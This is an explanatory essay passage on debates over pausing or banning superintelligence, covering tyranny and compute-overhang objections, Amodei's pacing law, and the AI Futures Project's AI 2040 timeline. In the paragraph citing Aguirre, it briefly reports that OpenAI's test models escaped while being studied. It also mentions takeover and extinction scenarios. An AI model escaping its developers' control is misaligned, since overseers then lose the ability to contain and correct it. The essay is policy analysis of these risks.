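Belrose's main objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) would apply even to a pause that worked. She argues that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. She considers such a tyranny an existential risk comparable to extinction, because humanity could not recover from it. Bostrom has a similar worry, and adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less openness and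 more interest in destructive uses.

Miotti answered in 2026 that a ban "does not mean a global regulator". He now relies on a coalition of strong countries instead of the international commission and joint laboratory proposed in *A Narrow Path*. This avoids a single world authority, but a coalition that polices other countries may be even less accountable than a commission in which weaker states have a vote.

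Governments also need more power to enforce a ban the longer it lasts. When a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips, they can watch a few buildings. As methods improve, an equally dangerous run needs fewer chips, and governments have to watch smaller companies, then universities, and perhaps eventually people's homes. Belrose's objection is therefore weak against a five-year ban and much stronger against a 50-year one.

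Scher and colleagues reply that a race could also end in tyranny, with a few people in charge of an obedient superintelligence. Which danger seems worse depends mostly on how likely each one is. Suppose a ban cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 4% but added a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. To reject that ban, a person would have to think tyranny more than three times as bad as extinction. But if the chance of extinction is only about 0.01%, as Dean Ball estimates, the ban would add the same 2% chance of tyranny while reducing the chance of extinction by at most 0.01 percentage points.

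### Chips and methods that accumulate during a halt

A ban on building superintelligence does not stop people from improving the chips and methods needed to build it. Belrose and Bostrom both warn of an "overhang", a stock of these improvements that developers could use all at once when a pause ended. If chips and methods kept improving at the rates that make a cost threshold go out of date, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much effective computation after five years. Without a ban, people would experience the same progress in small steps and have time to adjust to each one.

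PauseAI's proposal and the draft treaty would also restrict chip-making and research to prevent the overhang. But restricting research requires the kind of surveillance that worries Belrose, so the objection about power applies more strongly to a ban that deals well with the overhang.

Governments could instead release the overhang gradually. If they raised the limit on training fivefold each year and tested the resulting models each time, it would take a little over four years to use up a thousandfold gain. This only works if governments control how the ban ends. If it collapsed because a country broke away or a new administration repealed it, developers could use the whole gain at once. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether a ban would last until governments chose to lift it gradually. Bostrom's worst case is a ban that holds until anyone can build a superintelligence on an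 ordinary computer, by which time nobody could enforce the ban.

Belrose also expects a pause to harm safety research. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* predicts a "winter" in which researchers, with no new systems to test their ideas on, settle on plausible but false theories. For a similar reason, Bostrom thinks developers should move quickly to build AGI and then pause before releasing it widely. They could then study the actual system, and he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months.

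Aguirre would object that a finished system can escape or fall into the wrong hands while its makers study it, and OpenAI's test models did escape. The winter argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2023. Amodei says that a pause then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act for themselves. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. If a ban let researchers keep studying those models, they would have far more to learn from than when Belrose wrote, though their findings might not apply to much stronger systems.

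### Slowing down without a ban

Amodei wants to slow AI development, which he calls pacing. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for the tools to slow development, and his September essay proposed three steps towards doing so. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own staff have, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states.

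On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve itself, and control the pace of new models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives more detail on the last two. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an expert agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei does not propose any thresholds.

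On its own, the 90-day waiting period would allow four to six generations of models a year. Dean Ball wrote in early 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, that new models had been arriving every three to four months and that automated research might bring noticeably better ones every month or two. The wait would prevent releases that frequent but would hardly slow companies below their earlier pace. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI likewise complained in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the proposals would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line".

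Other critics quoted there question whether the rules would work or whether Anthropic would support them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one by one would only give companies a stamp of approval. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. Anthropic has made one sacrifice by postponing the training of its next model for at least six weeks.

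The AI Futures Project published a slower plan in July. The group had become known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In its sequel, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend delaying superintelligence by about ten years from the date they expect on the current path. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the stages:

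- **2029.** The United States and China agree to stop developing new models but keep running existing ones.
- **2030 to 2035.** Most of the world joins, and members hold AI at the level of top human experts while they spread it through the economy.
- **2035 to 2039.** The limit stays in place while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI and to check that they have succeeded.
- **From 2040.** Members relax the limit, and AI systems help to verify their successors.

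Kokotajlo and colleagues try to answer the objections about lost benefits and power together. Their scenario has no superintelligence, yet AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 and the economy doubles every year. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so the figure is more a hope than something a government should expect. To keep any one company or country from dominating, they would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up.

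Publishing everything makes the overhang worse, however. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued for restricting research ideas instead, because this would slow AI drastically and most of the benefit comes from slowing it. Another commenter answered that *AI 2040* expects any agreement to fall apart eventually, so it puts less weight on slowing AI than on getting alignment research ahead of it. Secrecy would slow alignment research as well as AI.

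Miotti rejects pacing, writing that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" because companies would still build the same uncontrollable system later. Sanders compares slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Miotti also says his ban would be less restrictive than pacing in one respect, because it would leave other AI development alone.

Pacing would help if people used the extra time well. Suppose that researchers had a 10% chance each year of learning how to control superintelligence. Two extra years would give them a 19% chance, and 20 years, the minimum in *A Narrow Path*, about 88%. Pacing would then help much less than a long ban. If researchers were likely to solve the problem within two years anyway, most of a 20-year ban would be unnecessary.

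A company can also slow down and then go ahead without learning what it was waiting to learn. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why Amodei expects to notice if this were true. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove Amodei's first reason for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", which is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would remain, and Mowshowitz presumes he would still say no.

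The AI Futures Project's position is much closer to Miotti's than Amodei's is. The project would limit AI to the level of top human experts for about a decade, which would work like a ban on superintelligence during that time, and Kokotajlo signed the Statement. But the project sees superintelligence as something to prepare for, whereas Miotti leaves open whether people should ever build it.
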